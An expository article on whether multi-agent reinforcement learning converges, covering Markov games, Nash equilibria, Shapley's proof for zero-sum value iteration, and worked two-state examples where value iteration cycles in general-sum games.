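# Does training several AI agents together settle down? Value iteration and best response in general-sum games

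## Games with several learners: states, policies, equilibrium and convergence

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs (agents) learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever has earned more. When a single agent faces a problem with finitely many states and actions, standard methods provably reach an optimal behaviour if the agent tries every action in every state often enough. The proof no longer applies when there is a second learner because, as Young (2016) writes in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, "the act of learning changes the thing to be learned". Each agent's best behaviour depends on what the other does, and both keep changing as they learn.

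Yang and Wang (2020) point out in *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective* that most of reinforcement learning's successes, from Go to robot control and autonomous driving, involve more than one agent. When agents train together, each agent's environment changes as the others learn. Game theorists have asked since the 1950s whether such a process settles down, so this section uses their vocabulary.

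### The game and its parts

The standard model is the Markov game, which game theorists usually call a stochastic game. Yang and Wang illustrate it with a road intersection where two cars meet and each can yield or rush. The formal definition, in the version that Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, use, has six parts:

- a set of states (at the intersection, the positions and speeds of the cars);
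- a set of agents;
- for each agent, the actions open to it in each state;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the chance that state s′ follows when the agents take the joint action a in state s;
- a reward function Rᵢ(s, a) for each agent i;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, by which a reward loses worth for every step of delay.

This reduces to a Markov decision process, the usual setting of reinforcement learning, when there is only one agent, and to a single game played repeatedly when there is only one state. A two-agent game is zero-sum if one agent's gain always equals the other's loss, and general-sum if nothing restricts the rewards. The intersection is general-sum because a crash hurts both drivers, but each would rather go first.

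A stationary policy gives the probability of each action in each state and does not change over time. A joint policy π does the same for joint actions. If the agents randomize independently, π(a | s) is the product of their separate probabilities. Otherwise, they have to be coordinated by something outside them, such as a referee or a shared signal.

Two quantities measure how well an agent does under a joint policy. Its value Vᵢ(s) is the discounted reward it can expect from state s onwards. Its Q-value Qᵢ(s, a) is the same expectation once the current joint action is fixed at a. Each defines the other:

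Vᵢ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Qᵢ(s, a)

Qᵢ(s, a) = Rᵢ(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) · Vᵢ(s′)

The first line averages over the agents' possible current actions. The second adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state. For a fixed π, these equations are linear and have exactly one solution.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example of a zero-sum game with two states, in which every joint action moves play to the other state and γ is 0.9. Under one pair of policies, the first agent's expected immediate reward is −0.3 in state 0 and 1.75 in state 1. Its values therefore satisfy V(0) = −0.3 + 0.9·V(1) and V(1) = 1.75 + 0.9·V(0), which give V(0) = 6.71 and V(1) = 7.79. These values depend on both agents' policies. If the opponent always plays a best response, the first agent can guarantee itself at most 4.74 from state 0.

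### Best response and Nash equilibrium

A best response is a policy that maximizes an agent's own return while the other agents' policies stay fixed. Finding one is a single-agent problem, because the other agents' choices average into the transition probabilities and rewards. The agent then faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose optimal policies are exactly its best responses. In the two-state game, the first agent could raise its expected immediate rewards to 0.5 and 2.25 by always taking the better action against that opponent, and its value in state 0 would increase from 6.71 to 13.29. The size of such a gain, called exploitability, is the usual measure of how far a set of policies is from stable.

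In a Nash equilibrium nobody has such a gain to make. It is a set of independent policies in which each is a best response to the rest: for every agent i, every state s and every alternative policy πᵢ′,

Vᵢ(s) under (πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(s) under (πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ),

where π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of everyone except i. An ε-equilibrium relaxes this and allows gains of at most ε. Nothing in the definition makes an equilibrium unique, or fair. Yang and Wang's intersection has one in which the first car rushes and the second yields, and another with the roles reversed.

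Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, proved that every discounted game with finitely many agents, states and actions has a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies. Fink had in mind firms that compete for a market over many periods, each weighing its current costs against the effect of its current choices on its future position. Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, published a companion result in the same journal volume.

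Fink's proof that an equilibrium exists starts with any joint policy x and has each agent calculate the best it could do against the others' parts of x. Fink showed that the update for this calculation is a contraction, meaning that each application shrinks the distance between any two sets of estimates by a fixed factor, the largest discount factor in the game. Repeating the update therefore leads to the same answer from any starting point, so every x has a well-defined set of best responses. Fink then used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology, to show that some x is in its own set of best responses, which makes it an equilibrium.

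The contraction holds only while the other agents' policies stay fixed. When every agent's policy can change, the proof uses Kakutani's theorem, which shows that a fixed point exists but not how to find it. An equilibrium therefore always exists, but the proof doesn't establish whether a given training procedure reaches one.

### Two procedures for finding an equilibrium

Value iteration works on the numbers. It starts from a guess at every agent's value in every state, often zero, and repeats three steps:

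1. For each state and joint action, compute the Q-values from the current values, using the second equation above.
2. At each state, treat those Q-values as the payoffs of a one-stage game, in which the agents choose once and play ends, and solve that game for an equilibrium.
3. Take each agent's expected payoff in that equilibrium as its new value for the state.

With one agent, step 2 means picking the largest Q-value. With two agents in a zero-sum game, each agent gets the same payoff in every equilibrium of the one-stage game, and Shapley proved in 1953 that the procedure converges. In a general-sum game, the one-stage game may have several equilibria with different payoffs, as the intersection does, so step 2 needs a selection rule to choose among them.

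Kearns, Mansour and Singh (2013) proved in *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games* that if a game ends after a known number of steps, value iteration finds a Nash equilibrium of the whole game, whatever rule is used to select a Nash equilibrium at each state. The running time grows with the square of the number of states. The argument works backwards from the end. The last step is an ordinary one-stage game, and each earlier step is a one-stage game whose payoffs include the value of equilibrium play afterwards. The resulting policies depend on how many steps remain. A discounted game that goes on forever has no last step to reason back from, and a stationary policy cannot change with the number of steps remaining, so value iteration gives a stationary policy only if it converges.

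Iterated best response works on the policies directly. It starts from any joint policy, computes one agent's best response while the others' policies stay fixed, replaces that agent's policy with the best response, and repeats. The agents can update in turn or all at once, and this choice can determine whether the process converges. Suppose both cars at the intersection plan to rush. If they update in turn, the first switches to yielding, rushing is then the second's best response, and the process stops. If they update together, both switch to yielding, then both switch back to rushing because the other is yielding, and the cycle repeats forever.

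When iterated best response stops, it has found a Nash equilibrium, since every agent is already playing a best response. But it may never stop, even if the agents take turns. In matching pennies, one agent wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. The first agent switches to match the second, the second switches to differ, and this repeats forever. The game has an equilibrium, in which both agents choose heads half the time, but iterated best response never reaches it.

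### What "converges" can mean

Young concludes that there is a fine line between what learning rules can and cannot achieve in games, and that where it falls depends partly on the form of convergence required. Researchers use at least four forms of convergence.

If the values settle in value iteration, that is strong evidence that the policies are close to an equilibrium. Zinkevich and colleagues note that if the last round changed no value by more than ε, the final policies form an approximate equilibrium with a slack on the order of εγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This expression equals 9ε when γ is 0.9 and 99ε when γ is 0.99. For agents that learn from play, steady returns are much weaker evidence. Garrido-Merchán had two copies of multiplicative weights, a rule that raises an action's probability exponentially with its accumulated payoff, play rock-paper-scissors against each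 other. A plot of one policy's win rate against the other stays flat because the two policies rotate together. Yet over 2,000 steps, the first agent's probability of playing rock fell from 0.40 to 0.14, and the pair drifted away from the equilibrium, in which both agents play each action with probability one third.

Last-iterate convergence means that the current policies settle. Anyone who plans to deploy the final checkpoint of a training run needs this form of convergence. A sequence of policies that repeats forever does not converge in this sense, even if it is a cyclic equilibrium, in which no agent gains by deviating at any stage. Where the policies settle also matters, because a learner can stall at a point that is not an equilibrium.

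Agents' average play may settle even when their policies do not. In fictitious play, a learning rule, each agent best-responds to the observed frequencies of the other's past actions. Garrido-Merchán ran it on matching pennies for 20,000 steps, after which both agents had played heads 50.25 per cent of the time, close to the equilibrium. This average was nearly unexploitable, but at every step each agent's policy was deterministic, so an opponent who knew the current policy would have won every time. Outside zero-sum games, even the average may approach only a weaker target, such as a coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over joint policies that no agent gains by opting out of in advance.

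Finally, play may stay near equilibrium most of the time. Young's version requires the agents' behaviour to be an ε-equilibrium in at least a fraction 1 − ε of all periods, so the agents may leave equilibrium repeatedly if they do so rarely. A rule that keeps a policy while it performs well and otherwise draws a new one at random can meet this requirement without ever settling on one policy.

A result that rules out one of these forms of convergence may not rule out the others. Many apparent disagreements about whether multi-agent training "converges" come from comparing a theorem about policies with a theorem about averages.

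### Planners and learners

Both procedures, as set out above, are planning methods. They assume someone who knows the transition chances and all the agents' rewards and can calculate with them. A learner knows neither and has to estimate from samples. Yang and Wang give the sampled counterpart of value iteration. After the agents take joint action a in state s and arrive in s′, agent i adjusts a single entry of its table:

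Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α · [Rᵢ + γ · Eᵢ(s′) − Qᵢ(s, a)]

Here α is a learning rate, and Eᵢ(s′) is agent i's payoff in the equilibrium that the selection rule picks for the one-stage game at s′. To compute Eᵢ(s′), the agent needs everyone's Q-values, and therefore some knowledge of everyone's rewards. Young doubts that such knowledge is realistic, and argues that a player can at most hope to know that an opponent's payoffs lie within some range.

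Kearns and colleagues studied an intermediate case, in which a planner has the reward tables but can only sample transitions from a simulator. Their algorithm computes near-equilibrium play for games of limited length. The computation per state does not depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially with the number of steps. Both agents must follow the same run of the algorithm, because small differences in the samples can change which equilibrium the selection rule picks, and strategies from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium together.

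In practice, many learners do not compute equilibria. Each agent runs a single-agent method and treats the others as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán points out that this reduction to a Markov decision process is correct while the others' policies are fixed, but that condition fails whenever all the agents learn at once. The transition probabilities and rewards that an agent is estimating then change as the other agents improve.

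If a planner with perfect knowledge of the game cycles instead of converging, a lack of data is not the cause, and better estimates will not fix it. A learner in the same game will not necessarily cycle, because it moves in small steps and explores at random, and so does not follow the same path as the planner.

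## Why value iteration converges when two agents' interests are opposed

When two agents have exactly opposed interests, value iteration converges in every game with finitely many states and actions, as Shapley proved in *Stochastic Games* (1953). The same paper introduced the Markov game, which Solan and Vieille describe in their retrospective, *Stochastic games* (2015), as the first general dynamic model of a game.

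Player 2's reward is always the negative of player 1's, so a single number per state, the value V(s) to player 1, describes both agents' prospects. Player 1 tries to raise V(s) and player 2 tries to lower it.

### The proof

In a game played only once, a table A lists the payoffs to player 1. Player 1 can choose the mixture of actions whose worst-case expected payoff is highest, and player 2 can choose the mixture whose worst-case expected loss is lowest. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that this payoff and this loss are equal. Player 1's expected payoff is this common value, val(A), in every equilibrium of the game, so value iteration needs no rule for choosing among equilibria here.

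If every payoff in the table changes by at most d, the value of the game also changes by at most d. If player 1 keeps its old mixture, its expected payoff is an average of table entries, none of which has fallen by more than d, so it still guarantees itself at least val(A) − d. By the same argument, player 2's old mixture keeps player 1 to at most val(A) + d.

In a Markov game, value iteration builds a table of Q-values for each state from the current guess at the values. Take two different guesses, V and W, and let D be the largest difference between them in any state. The two Q-tables contain the same immediate rewards, so they differ only in the discounted value of the next state. That difference is γ times an average of differences no larger than D, so no entry differs by more than γD. The values of the one-stage games then differ by at most γD too:

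max |V_new − W_new| ≤ γ · max |V − W|

The update is therefore a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, V\*, because two fixed points at distance D would have to satisfy D ≤ γD, which forces D to be zero. Repeating the update from any starting guess converges to V\*. Fink's update for general-sum games was a contraction only while the other agents' policies stayed fixed, but this one shrinks the distance even though both players re-optimize at every sweep (one update of all the states).

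The fixed point also gives the players their policies. At each state, player 1 uses its optimal mixture for the one-stage game built from V\*. Whatever player 2 does, player 1's expected reward now plus γ times the expected V\* at the next state is at least V\* at the current state. Applying this n times shows that player 1's expected total discounted reward from state s is at least V\*(s) minus a remainder that shrinks like γⁿ. Player 2 can hold player 1 to V\*(s) in the same way. The two policies are stationary and form a Nash equilibrium, so neither player could do better by switching, even to a policy that remembers the past.

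In Shapley's own version, every joint action ends the game with probability at least s, and 1 − s replaces the discount factor γ (Kalogiannis, 2021, *Shapley's Stochastic Games*).

The proof also shows how long to run the procedure. After n sweeps, the error is at most γⁿ times the initial error. With γ = 3/4, this bound is just over 1% of the initial error after 16 sweeps and 0.75% after 17. With γ = 0.99, getting below 1% can take 459 sweeps. A planner who doesn't know the initial error can instead stop once a sweep barely changes the values, as in the bound from Zinkevich and colleagues.

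### A two-state example

In the following game, only one player has a choice in each state, and γ is 3/4. The rewards are player 1's, and player 2 gets the negative of each.

| State | Who chooses | Keep | Send |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | Reward 1, stay in state 1 | Reward 0, go to state 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 | Reward 3, stay in state 2 | Reward 0, go to state 1 |

Solving the one-stage game at a state means taking the larger of two numbers if player 1 chooses there and the smaller if player 2 does:

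V(1) ← max(1 + ¾·V(1), ¾·V(2))

V(2) ← min(3 + ¾·V(2), ¾·V(1))

The first sweep from (0, 0) gives V(1) = max(1, 0) = 1 and V(2) = min(3, 0) = 0. The second sweep gives V(1) = max(1.75, 0) = 1.75 and V(2) = min(3, 0.75) = 0.75. The table below shows this run and a second one that starts from 12 in both states, the most player 1 could ever collect.

| Sweeps | From (0, 0) | From (12, 12) | Largest difference |
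|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (12, 12) | 12 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (10, 9) | 9 |
| 2 | (1.75, 0.75) | (8.5, 7.5) | 6.75 |
| 3 | (2.31, 1.31) | (7.38, 6.38) | 5.06 |
| 17 | (3.97, 2.97) | (4.06, 3.06) | 0.09 |

Each sweep multiplies the difference between the runs by exactly 3/4, so the bound is tight in this game. Both runs approach (4, 3). Player 1 keeps in state 1 and collects 1 at every step, which is worth 1/(1 − ¾) = 4. In state 2, player 2 would lose a total of 12 by keeping, so player 2 sends play back to state 1, and the one-step delay reduces player 1's value from 4 to 3. These choices are already best in the first sweep of both runs, but the values take longer to converge.

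Most games in which both players choose at once need randomized policies, and value iteration handles those too. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) gives a small example. Player 1 chooses top or bottom while player 2 chooses left or right. After top and left, player 1 gets nothing and they play again. After top and right, or bottom and left, player 1 gets 1 at every step forever. After bottom and right, player 1 gets nothing forever. If values are scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 in total, the update for the value v of the one undecided state is v ← 1/(2 − γv). With γ = 3/4 and a starting guess of 0, the successive estimates are 0.5, 0.615, 0.65 and 0.661, and they approach 2/3. In equilibrium, player 1 plays top two thirds of the time and player 2 plays left two thirds of the time. Near the end, each sweep reduces the error by about two thirds,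 compared with the guaranteed reduction of a quarter.

### Procedures that fail in zero-sum games

Shapley's theorem covers value iteration, and other procedures can fail to converge in the same games. In matching pennies, which is zero-sum, iterated best response cycles forever. With a stake of 1, player 1's payoff alternates between −1 and 1 and never settles at the game's value of 0.

Starting from a randomized strategy does not prevent the cycle. If player 2 shows heads 60% of the time, the best response for player 1, who wins when the coins match, is to show heads every time, and the cycle begins. Both actions are best responses only against an exact 50–50 mixture, and even then a player who picks one of them outright restarts the cycle. Value iteration solves this game in a single sweep because it computes the mixture that does best against the opponent's worst-case reply, whereas a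 best response is computed against the opponent's current strategy. Fictitious play and smoothed replies can each remove the problem.

The two-state game has an equilibrium without randomization, and iterated best response stops there. If both players start by keeping, player 1 switches to sending (9 instead of 4 from state 1), player 2 switches to sending, player 1 goes back to keeping, and neither wants to change again. But according to *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics*, Goldman showed that the chance of such an equilibrium goes to zero in zero-sum games with random payoffs as the number of strategies grows.

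Policy iteration is a standard way to speed up planning, but a version of it for zero-sum Markov games can fail to converge. In a Markov decision process, policy iteration takes the policy that looks best under the current values, computes that policy's exact value by solving linear equations, and repeats. Each new policy is at least as good as the last. In 1969, Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak extended this to zero-sum Markov games by solving the one-stage games to get a policy for each player and then computing the exact value of that pair. Van der Wal showed in 1978 that their method can loop forever. Steady progress is not guaranteed because a pair's value may rise either when player 1 improves or when player 2 gets worse.

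Filar and Tolwinski proposed a fix in 1991. A state's residual is the amount by which another sweep of value iteration would change its value, and the residuals are all zero only at V\*. Filar and Tolwinski treated the 1969 method as Newton's method for driving the sum of squared residuals to zero. They kept its direction but shortened each step until the sum fell by enough. The method cannot cycle if every step lowers the sum, and they published a proof that it converges.

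The proof assumes that a short enough step always reduces the sum of squared residuals. Badger, Huang and Petrik (2026), in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, found a game where no step does. It has three states, γ is 0.6, and player 1 has no choices. In the first state, player 2 picks one of two routes with the same immediate reward. The first leads to a state that gives player 1 a reward of −½ every period forever, and the second to a state that gives +½. Player 2 should take the first route. But if all values start at zero, the routes look equally good, and the method may break the tie the wrong way. It then computes a direction as if player 2 goes to the +½ state. After a step of any size t in that direction, player 2 strictly prefers the other route, and the sum of squared residuals is 1 + 0.12t + 1.13t². This is more than its starting value of 1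 for every positive t, so the method keeps shortening the step and never moves.

The cause is a kink in the sum of squared residuals, which is smooth while each player's preferred actions stay the same but can change slope abruptly where a preference switches. Badger and colleagues doubt that the problem would go away even if a run almost never landed exactly on a kink, since the run might take ever smaller steps towards one without passing it.

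Their repair, residual conditioned policy iteration, tests each fast step before accepting it. It computes the exact value of the new pair of policies as before, then finds the largest residual. If a limited number of ordinary sweeps can bring that residual below γ times its previous level, the method runs them and keeps the result. Otherwise it discards the new values and does one sweep of value iteration from the old ones. The residual therefore falls to at most γ times its previous level each round, apart from small numerical errors in solving the one-stage games, so convergence again follows from Shapley's contraction.

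On test games with 200 to 1,000 states, the repaired method took a median of 2.3 seconds, compared with 253 seconds for value iteration. The two unsafe methods were about as fast as the repaired one, at 2.3 seconds for the 1969 version and 2.4 for Filar and Tolwinski's. But the 1969 method got stuck in a cycle on some of the larger inventory problems, in which a planner controls stock against an adversary who picks the transition probabilities.

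### Learning without knowing the game

The contraction carries over to agents that learn from samples. *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) introduced minimax-Q, the sampled form of value iteration for zero-sum games. It updates with the value of the one-stage game at the next state, whereas ordinary Q-learning uses the largest Q-value. The agent has to see its opponent's actions, but it doesn't need a separate table of the opponent's Q-values because these are the negatives of its own.

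Littman tested the method on a simple form of soccer on a 4-by-5 grid. He trained two policies with minimax-Q and two with Q-learning, each for a million steps. With each method, one policy trained against a random opponent and the other against a copy of itself. Littman then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The minimax-Q policies won 35% and 37.5% of their games against the challengers, somewhat below the 50% an optimal policy would win. The Q-learning policies won none, because Q-learning produces deterministic policies and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. Before this test, the Q-learning policy trained against its copy had looked the strongest of the four, winning 99.5% of games against a random opponent and 76.3% against a hand-built one.

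In 1994, Littman had no proof that minimax-Q converges. *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* (Littman and Szepesvári, 1996) extended the main convergence results for single-agent learning to two-player games. *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Szepesvári and Littman, 1999) gave a general theorem that derives the convergence of such learners from that of a simpler procedure, which updates all states together. For minimax-Q, that procedure is Shapley's value iteration. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalls learning only later that Shapley's proof existed and that it predated the Markov decision process. Littman also concedes that an uncooperative opponent can confine the learner to a small part of the game, and that the learner may then play very badly elsewhere.

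Minimax-Q needs to observe the opponent's actions. Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, an October paper, removes this requirement. Each player sees only the states, its own actions and its own rewards, and learns from one continuous run of play. The guarantee concerns last-iterate convergence. Add up what each player could gain by switching to a best response. After t steps, with high probability, this gap is at most on the order of

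(A + B) · (L + 1)^¼ / ((1 − γ)^(9/4) · t^¼)

up to logarithmic factors, where A and B are the numbers of actions and L is a bound on travel times between states. The best earlier guarantee for the same setting shrank slightly slower than t^(−1/9). Under the new rate, halving the bound takes about 16 times as many steps, compared with more than 500 times before.

That is still slow compared with planning. Cutting the bound to 1% of its level takes about 100 million times as many steps, while value iteration with γ = 3/4 needs 17 sweeps to cut its error by a similar proportion. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the same contrast for reinforcement learning in general, where exact planning converges geometrically and learning from samples has much weaker guarantees.

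Zhang's algorithm keeps its value estimates fixed until play has visited every state, then changes them by a small, capped amount. Each player's policy therefore has time to adapt to the current one-stage games before those games change. An extra term in the policy update keeps every action's probability above zero, and the algorithm weakens this term more slowly when the value estimates lag behind. Both players reach identical value estimates without communicating, because each can work out the other's reward by flipping the sign of its own. In a general-sum game, a player's own reward doesn't reveal the other's.

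The guarantee requires both players to run this algorithm. It also requires that, under every pair of stationary policies, the expected time to get from any state to any other is at most L. Matching pennies meets this condition because it has only one state. The two-state game above does not, because when player 1 keeps in state 1, as it should, play never reaches state 2. Value iteration avoids this problem because a planner updates both states in every sweep, whether or not play would reach them.

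## How value iteration fails when interests are mixed: a two-state example

Changing player 2's rewards in the two-state game above is enough to stop value iteration from converging. In the version that Zinkevich and colleagues built, the states, the moves, player 1's rewards and the discount factor of 3/4 are the same as before, but player 2's reward is no longer the negative of player 1's:

| State | Who chooses | Keep | Send |
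|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | (1, 0), stay in state 1 | (0, 3), go to state 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 | (3, 1), stay in state 2 | (0, 0), go to state 1 |

Each pair lists player 1's reward first. Player 1 wants play to stay in state 2, where it earns 3 per step and player 2 earns 1. Player 2 earns 3 each time player 1 sends in state 1, so both players can gain from a send. Afterwards, though, player 2 would rather return play to state 1 and collect another 3.

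### The best-response cycle

There are four pairs of deterministic policies. If player 1 sends and player 2 keeps, for example, play reaches state 2 and stays there. Player 1 then collects 3 at every step, which is worth 3/(1 − ¾) = 12 from state 2 and ¾ · 12 = 9 from state 1. The same kind of calculation gives the other values:

| Player 1 / player 2 | Player 1's values in states 1 and 2 | Player 2's values in states 1 and 2 | Who gains by changing |
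|---|---|---|---|
| Keep / keep | 4, 12 | 0, 4 | Player 1, by sending (4 to 9) |
| Send / keep | 9, 12 | 6, 4 | Player 2, by sending (4 to 5.14) |
| Send / send | 0, 0 | 6.86, 5.14 | Player 1, by keeping (0 to 4) |
| Keep / send | 4, 3 | 0, 0 | Player 2, by keeping (0 to 4) |

Each gain in the last column is for the state in which the player who gains chooses. Each change leads to the next row, and the last leads back to the first, so iterated best response never stops. Only one player wants to change in each row, so the players follow the same cycle whether they update in turn or simultaneously.

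Fink's theorem guarantees a stationary equilibrium, so the equilibrium must involve randomization. A player randomizes only if both of its actions are worth the same to it, and that condition determines everything else:

- If player 1 is indifferent in state 1, its value there is what it would get by keeping forever, so V₁(1) = 4. Sending must also be worth 4, so ¾ · V₁(2) = 4 and V₁(2) = 16/3.
- In state 2, player 1 gets 3 + ¾ · 16/3 = 7 if player 2 keeps and ¾ · 4 = 3 if player 2 sends. If player 2 sends with probability q, then V₁(2) = 7 − 4q, which equals 16/3 only when q = 5/12.
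- By the same reasoning, player 2's indifference gives V₂(2) = 4 and V₂(1) = 16/3. If player 1 sends with probability p, then V₂(1) = 4 + 2p, so p = 2/3.

This is the only stationary equilibrium. If either player randomizes, it must be indifferent between its actions, which happens only when the other player uses one particular probability strictly between 0 and 1. The other player is therefore randomizing as well, so it must also be indifferent.

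Zinkevich and colleagues call these games NoSDE games (pronounced "nasty") because they have no stationary deterministic equilibrium. They proved that every NoSDE game has exactly one stationary equilibrium. They found it surprising that such games exist. In matching pennies, a player randomizes so that the opponent, who chooses at the same moment, can't predict the choice. That reason is absent here, because only one player chooses at a time and both always know the state.

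### Value iteration from zero

The one-stage games are easy to solve here because only one player has a choice in each state. The equilibrium is whichever option that player values more, and that choice determines the other player's value.

In state 1, player 1 compares 1 + ¾·V₁(1) for keeping with ¾·V₁(2) for sending. Player 2 then receives ¾·V₂(1) or 3 + ¾·V₂(2). In state 2, player 2 compares 1 + ¾·V₂(2) for keeping with ¾·V₂(1) for sending, and player 1 receives 3 + ¾·V₁(2) or ¾·V₁(1). Starting from zero, the first eight sweeps are:

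| Sweep | Player 1's options (keep, send) | Player 2's options (keep, send) | Choices | Player 1's new values | Player 2's new values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | Keep / keep | 1.00, 3.00 | 0.00, 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.75, 2.25 | 1.75, 0.00 | Send / keep | 2.25, 5.25 | 3.75, 1.75 |
| 3 | 2.69, 3.94 | 2.31, 2.81 | Send / send | 3.94, 1.69 | 4.31, 2.81 |
| 4 | 3.95, 1.27 | 3.11, 3.23 | Keep / send | 3.95, 2.95 | 3.23, 3.23 |
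| 5 | 3.96, 2.21 | 3.43, 2.43 | Keep / keep | 3.96, 5.21 | 2.43, 3.43 |
| 6 | 3.97, 3.91 | 3.57, 1.82 | Keep / keep | 3.97, 6.91 | 1.82, 3.57 |
| 7 | 3.98, 5.18 | 3.68, 1.36 | Send / keep | 5.18, 8.18 | 5.68, 3.68 |
| 8 | 4.89, 6.14 | 3.76, 4.26 | Send / send | 6.14, 3.89 | 5.76, 4.26 |

The choices follow the best-response cycle, except that keep/keep lasts for two sweeps after the first round. This five-sweep pattern repeats forever. Player 1 sends only when its value in state 2 exceeds its value in state 1 by more than 4/3, and player 2 sends only when its value in state 1 exceeds its value in state 2 by more than 4/3, so the choices depend only on these two differences. After any send/keep sweep, player 1's difference is exactly 3 and player 2's is exactly 2, as in sweeps 2 and 7, so the same choices follow each time.

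The values also approach a loop. Player 1's value in state 1 eventually cycles through 6.10, 6.82, 6.12, 5.59 and 5.19. All five are well above the equilibrium value of 4, so averaging over the sweeps doesn't recover the equilibrium either.

A different rule for selecting equilibria would not help in the run above. Theorem 4 of Zinkevich and colleagues shows that, starting from zero, the values fail to converge to the equilibrium values under every rule that selects an equilibrium of each one-stage game. All such rules make the same choices in this run because the two options are never tied. This includes rules that select correlated equilibria, in which a referee coordinates the players, because only one player has a choice to make.

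Their Theorem 3 covers every starting guess in every NoSDE game, for the rule that selects the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Even a run that starts from the exact equilibrium values moves away from them. At those values in the two-state game, both players are indifferent between sending and keeping, so the rule breaks the ties by having player 1 send (a total of 10 instead of 8) and player 2 keep (11 instead of 7). This send/keep sweep puts the run in the five-sweep loop immediately.

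### Where Shapley's proof breaks

Shapley's proof uses the fact that changing each payoff in a zero-sum one-stage game by at most d changes the game's value by at most d. Sweep 6 shows how this bound fails when interests are mixed. Player 1's options in state 1 are nearly tied, at 3.97 and 3.91, but player 2's value there is 1.82 if player 1 keeps and 5.57 if player 1 sends.

Suppose that the estimate of V₁(2) before this sweep had been 5.31 instead of 5.21, with the other three estimates unchanged. Sending would then have been worth 3.99 to player 1, so it would have sent, and player 2's value would have been 5.57. So two sets of estimates that differ by 0.1 can lead to values that differ by 3.75, whereas a contraction with γ = 3/4 would have allowed a difference of at most 0.075. The problem persists because in every round of the loop the gap between player 1's options narrows to exactly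 0.0625, while the difference for player 2 is exactly 3.75.

The jump occurs in the value of the player who isn't choosing. Player 1's own value doesn't jump, because the larger of two numbers can't change by more than the numbers do. In a zero-sum game, a near-tie for one player is also a near-tie for the other, because their payoffs are negatives of each other. The same is true if the players share a single reward, and Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich (2005), in *Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games*, list both zero-sum and common-interest games as cases where value iteration converges. When interests are mixed, a choice that hardly matters to one player can matter a great deal to the other.

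Garrido-Merchán distinguishes this problem from the better-known one of multiple equilibria, because the update can fail to be a contraction even when the agents have a rule for selecting an equilibrium. In the run above, every one-stage game has a single equilibrium, so the agents don't need such a rule, but value iteration still cycles.

Greenwald and colleagues describe a second two-state game with the same problem. Two players, A and B, take turns until one of them quits. If A quits, A gets 1 and B loses 2. If B quits, A gets 2 and B loses 1. Passing earns nothing, and γ is 2/3. When B will quit, A prefers to pass and wait for the 2. When A always passes, B prefers to pass too, because passing forever gives B 0, which is better than losing 1. A then prefers to quit and take the 1. But when A will quit, B prefers to quit first, because losing 1 now is better than losing 2 a step later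 (4/3 after discounting). A then prefers to pass again, and the cycle repeats. Starting from values of zero, value iteration enters an exact four-sweep loop at the second sweep.

### Why Q-values are not enough

Suppose that a planner has somehow found the exact equilibrium Q-values of the first game:

| State and action | Player 1's Q-value | Player 2's Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, keep | 4 | 4 |
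| State 1, send | 4 | 6 |
| State 2, keep | 7 | 4 |
| State 2, send | 3 | 4 |

The table shows that player 1 is indifferent in state 1 and player 2 is indifferent in state 2, but not how often either should send. Theorem 1 of Zinkevich and colleagues states that no method can work out these frequencies from the Q-values alone, because for every NoSDE game there is another with identical equilibrium Q-values and a different equilibrium.

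Greenwald and colleagues give examples of different games that share the same table. If we add 1 to two of player 1's rewards, it gets 1 for sending in state 1 and 4 when player 2 keeps in state 2. For player 1 to be indifferent in state 1, 1 + ¾·V₁(2) must now equal 4, so V₁(2) falls from 16/3 to 4. The higher reward and the lower future value cancel, so all eight numbers in the table stay the same. But player 2's probability of sending must now satisfy 7 − 4q = 4, which gives q = 3/4 instead of 5/12. The same cancellation works for any added amount between −1 and 7/4, so infinitely many games share this table.

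A method that uses only the table must return the same policies for all of these games, and those policies can be correct for at most one of them. For example, if the players used the original equilibrium policies in the modified game, player 1 could raise its value in state 1 from 6.51 to 7.05 by always sending.

The theorem applies to learners as well as planners. More experience can make a learner's Q-values more accurate, but even exact Q-values are insufficient here.

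In a footnote, Zinkevich and colleagues note that an algorithm might get around the theorem by storing state values as well as Q-values and using both to derive the policy. That would work in this example, because the missing number is V₁(2), and knowing it lets us solve 7 − 4q = V₁(2) for q. They knew of no existing algorithm that did this, and they did not pursue the idea. The planner would also still need a procedure that converges to the right values, which value iteration in its usual form does not do. Zinkevich and colleagues instead kept value iteration and treated its repeating policies as a cyclic equilibrium.

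### Why a known end makes the difference

In a paper that first appeared in 2000, Kearns and colleagues had already found that value iteration can fail in discounted general-sum games that never end. Their counterexample applies to any fixed rule for choosing among Nash equilibria, and at infinitely many sweeps the policies are not even an approximate equilibrium. The two-state game also keeps the policies away from equilibrium, since one of the players could always gain at least 1.14 by changing policy, whichever pair value iteration has reached.

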